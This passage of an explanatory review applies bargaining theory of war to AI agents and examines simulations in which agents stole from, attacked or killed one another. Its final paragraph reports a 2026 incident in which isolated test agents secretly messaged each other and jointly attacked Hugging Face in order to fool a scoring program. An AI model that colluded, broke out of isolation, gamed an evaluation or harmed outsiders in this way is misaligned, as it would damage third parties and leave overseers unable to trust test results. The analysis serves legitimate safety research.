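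More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let the first side win a war with probability p, and let the two sides lose a and b from the fighting itself. Any peaceful division that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b is at least as good for both as war. The width of this range is a + b, the total loss from fighting, so there is more room for a deal when war is more destructive.

Fearon identified two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal. One is private information. If Weakville has secretly improved its army and believes its chance of winning is 50%, it will demand at least 50 − 10 = 40 units. Strongland doesn't know this and still demands 70, so the two demands add up to more than the 100 units available. Weakville could announce its new strength, but a state that was still weak would say the same thing to get a better deal, so Strongland has little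 reason to believe it.

The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the territory yields 100 units a year for two years, and whoever wins a war this year keeps it for both. Strongland's chance of winning is 80% now but will fall to 30% next year. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units. If it waits, Weakville can offer it all 100 units this year, but next year Weakville would rather fight than accept less than 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, which leaves at most 40 for Strongland. Waiting therefore gives Strongland at most 140 units, so it attacks. Both would be better off if Weakville could promise Strongland 60 units next year instead of 40, but once Weakville is stronger it has no reason to keep that promise.

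Powell (2006) argues that conflicts over prizes that can't be divided are also commitment problems. If two agents need the same single dose of medicine, they could toss a coin for it and avoid the harm of a fight. This works only if the loser accepts the result, and an agent that will die without the medicine may prefer to fight.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies this reasoning to AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general intelligence at or above the human level. Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. AGIs might fight because a conflict isn't costly to them in this sense, even if it is terrible for people, or because being highly capable isn't enough to avoid a costly one. The distinction helps to sort the simulations:

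| Simulation | Was there a peaceful outcome that both sides preferred? | Could agents make a deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Often, when both agents shot | No |
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent test | No, because the killer got all the energy and lost none | They could talk and share energy, but not enforce a promise |
| Chupilkin's game | Yes, if both attacked | In one version they could talk, but not enforce a promise |
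| Emergence World | Probably, in long feuds | They could talk, transfer credits and vote on rules |

Gathering therefore shows that agents can have an incentive to remove a rival, but not that they would act on it if they could negotiate. The same is true of Moroni and colleagues' simulation, where no action let a poor agent buy off a rich one by handing over sugar. The bargaining argument doesn't apply to the two-agent test, because killing wasted nothing. Agents lose the main reason to negotiate when a designer lets them attack without using up resources and lets the winner take everything.

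Emergence World comes closest to a fair test of the bargaining argument. Its agents could make offers, pay each other and pass rules with real penalties, yet Gemini's agents kept committing crimes for 15 days. This is evidence that agents won't necessarily make deals even when they can. But the argument is about agents that recognise a good deal when one is available, and the researchers used cheaper models, which may be worse at this than each company's best.

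Both of Fearon's problems could be easier or harder for more capable AI systems than for states. Two programs might let each other inspect their code, which could reveal their strength and make their promises believable, unless one of them can alter its code afterwards or keep a copy elsewhere. Rapid progress makes commitment harder, because a system that expects its rival to overtake it soon is in Strongland's position. An outside authority that punishes broken agreements would help. Real AI systems have owners who could do this, while most of the simulated worlds had no authority above the agents.

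### Do long simulations give early warning?

Tests of AI agents typically give one agent a well-defined task that takes minutes or hours. Akkil and colleagues argue that such tests miss the dangers that matter most once companies leave agents running for weeks among other companies' agents. A small bias can grow as an agent rereads its memories and other agents react to it. They conclude that safety researchers should evaluate the whole system, including the other agents and the environment, not just the model.

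Their own data give this some support. Kade, the Claude agent that turned on its neighbour in the mixed town, committed its first violation on the tenth day, so a one-week test would have missed it. But the fighting in Grok's town began within hours, so a short test with several agents would have revealed it. Akkil and colleagues used more agents and a longer test than ordinary evaluations do, so their results can't show how much each change contributes. Running ten agents for one day and one agent for 15 days would help to separate the two effects.

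Akkil and colleagues also report that the five towns visibly diverged within the first week, and suggest that researchers could use early records to predict how a society will end up. Crime alone would have been a poor predictor of survival, since everyone in Gemini's violent town survived and everyone in GPT-5 mini's fairly peaceful one died. A useful forecast would need other signs, such as whether agents were earning enough credits to recharge. The researchers would also have to make the forecast before they knew the outcome, for runs they had not used to develop it.

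The mixed town shows how easy it is to misread such a record. Its crime count rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. But only three of the ten agents were still alive at the end, and two agents had committed 91% of the violations. The count would also have levelled off if the worst offenders had died or the others had too few neighbours left to rob. Violations per living agent per day would show whether the survivors had become more peaceful.

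Outside experts see value in these long runs but doubt they can predict much. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University describes Emergence World as a way to stress-test a range of possibilities, not a direct forecast of how agents will behave. She thinks long and short tests complement each other, because an open-ended world produces so much data and so many interactions that causes are hard to isolate. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warns against "overinterpreting single runs". He thinks such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they reveal.

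Akkil and colleagues partly anticipated Chiera's concern. They gave all five towns the same schedule of weather and news, and say that anyone who wants a more controlled experiment can switch these feeds off. Kosowski's warning still applies to the published figures, which cover only one run per town. It applies most to details such as who robbed whom and on which day.

Even a result that other researchers could reproduce might not apply outside the simulated town, in a real workplace. The agents could punch and steal because the designers gave them tools for it, and a deployed assistant would have different tools, different instructions and people who might intervene. Adding one sentence about a game seemed to change how often GPT-4o attacked, so a model may also behave differently when it treats its situation as real. It is also hard to tell from a simulation whether agents are responding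 to their circumstances or repeating stories from their training text. Developers can learn what to look for from a violent run, but they can't use it to estimate how likely the same behavior is elsewhere.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. As in Gathering, the agents earned nothing for the attack itself. They also acted together, as Turchin and Burtsev's starlings did, and some risked failing their own task to help the others. But they weren't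 competing over a scarce supply, Hugging Face was not a rival group, and no agent needed the attack to survive. The incident looks more like collusion than conflict, and it began mostly with agents that had been given impossible tasks without knowing they were impossible.
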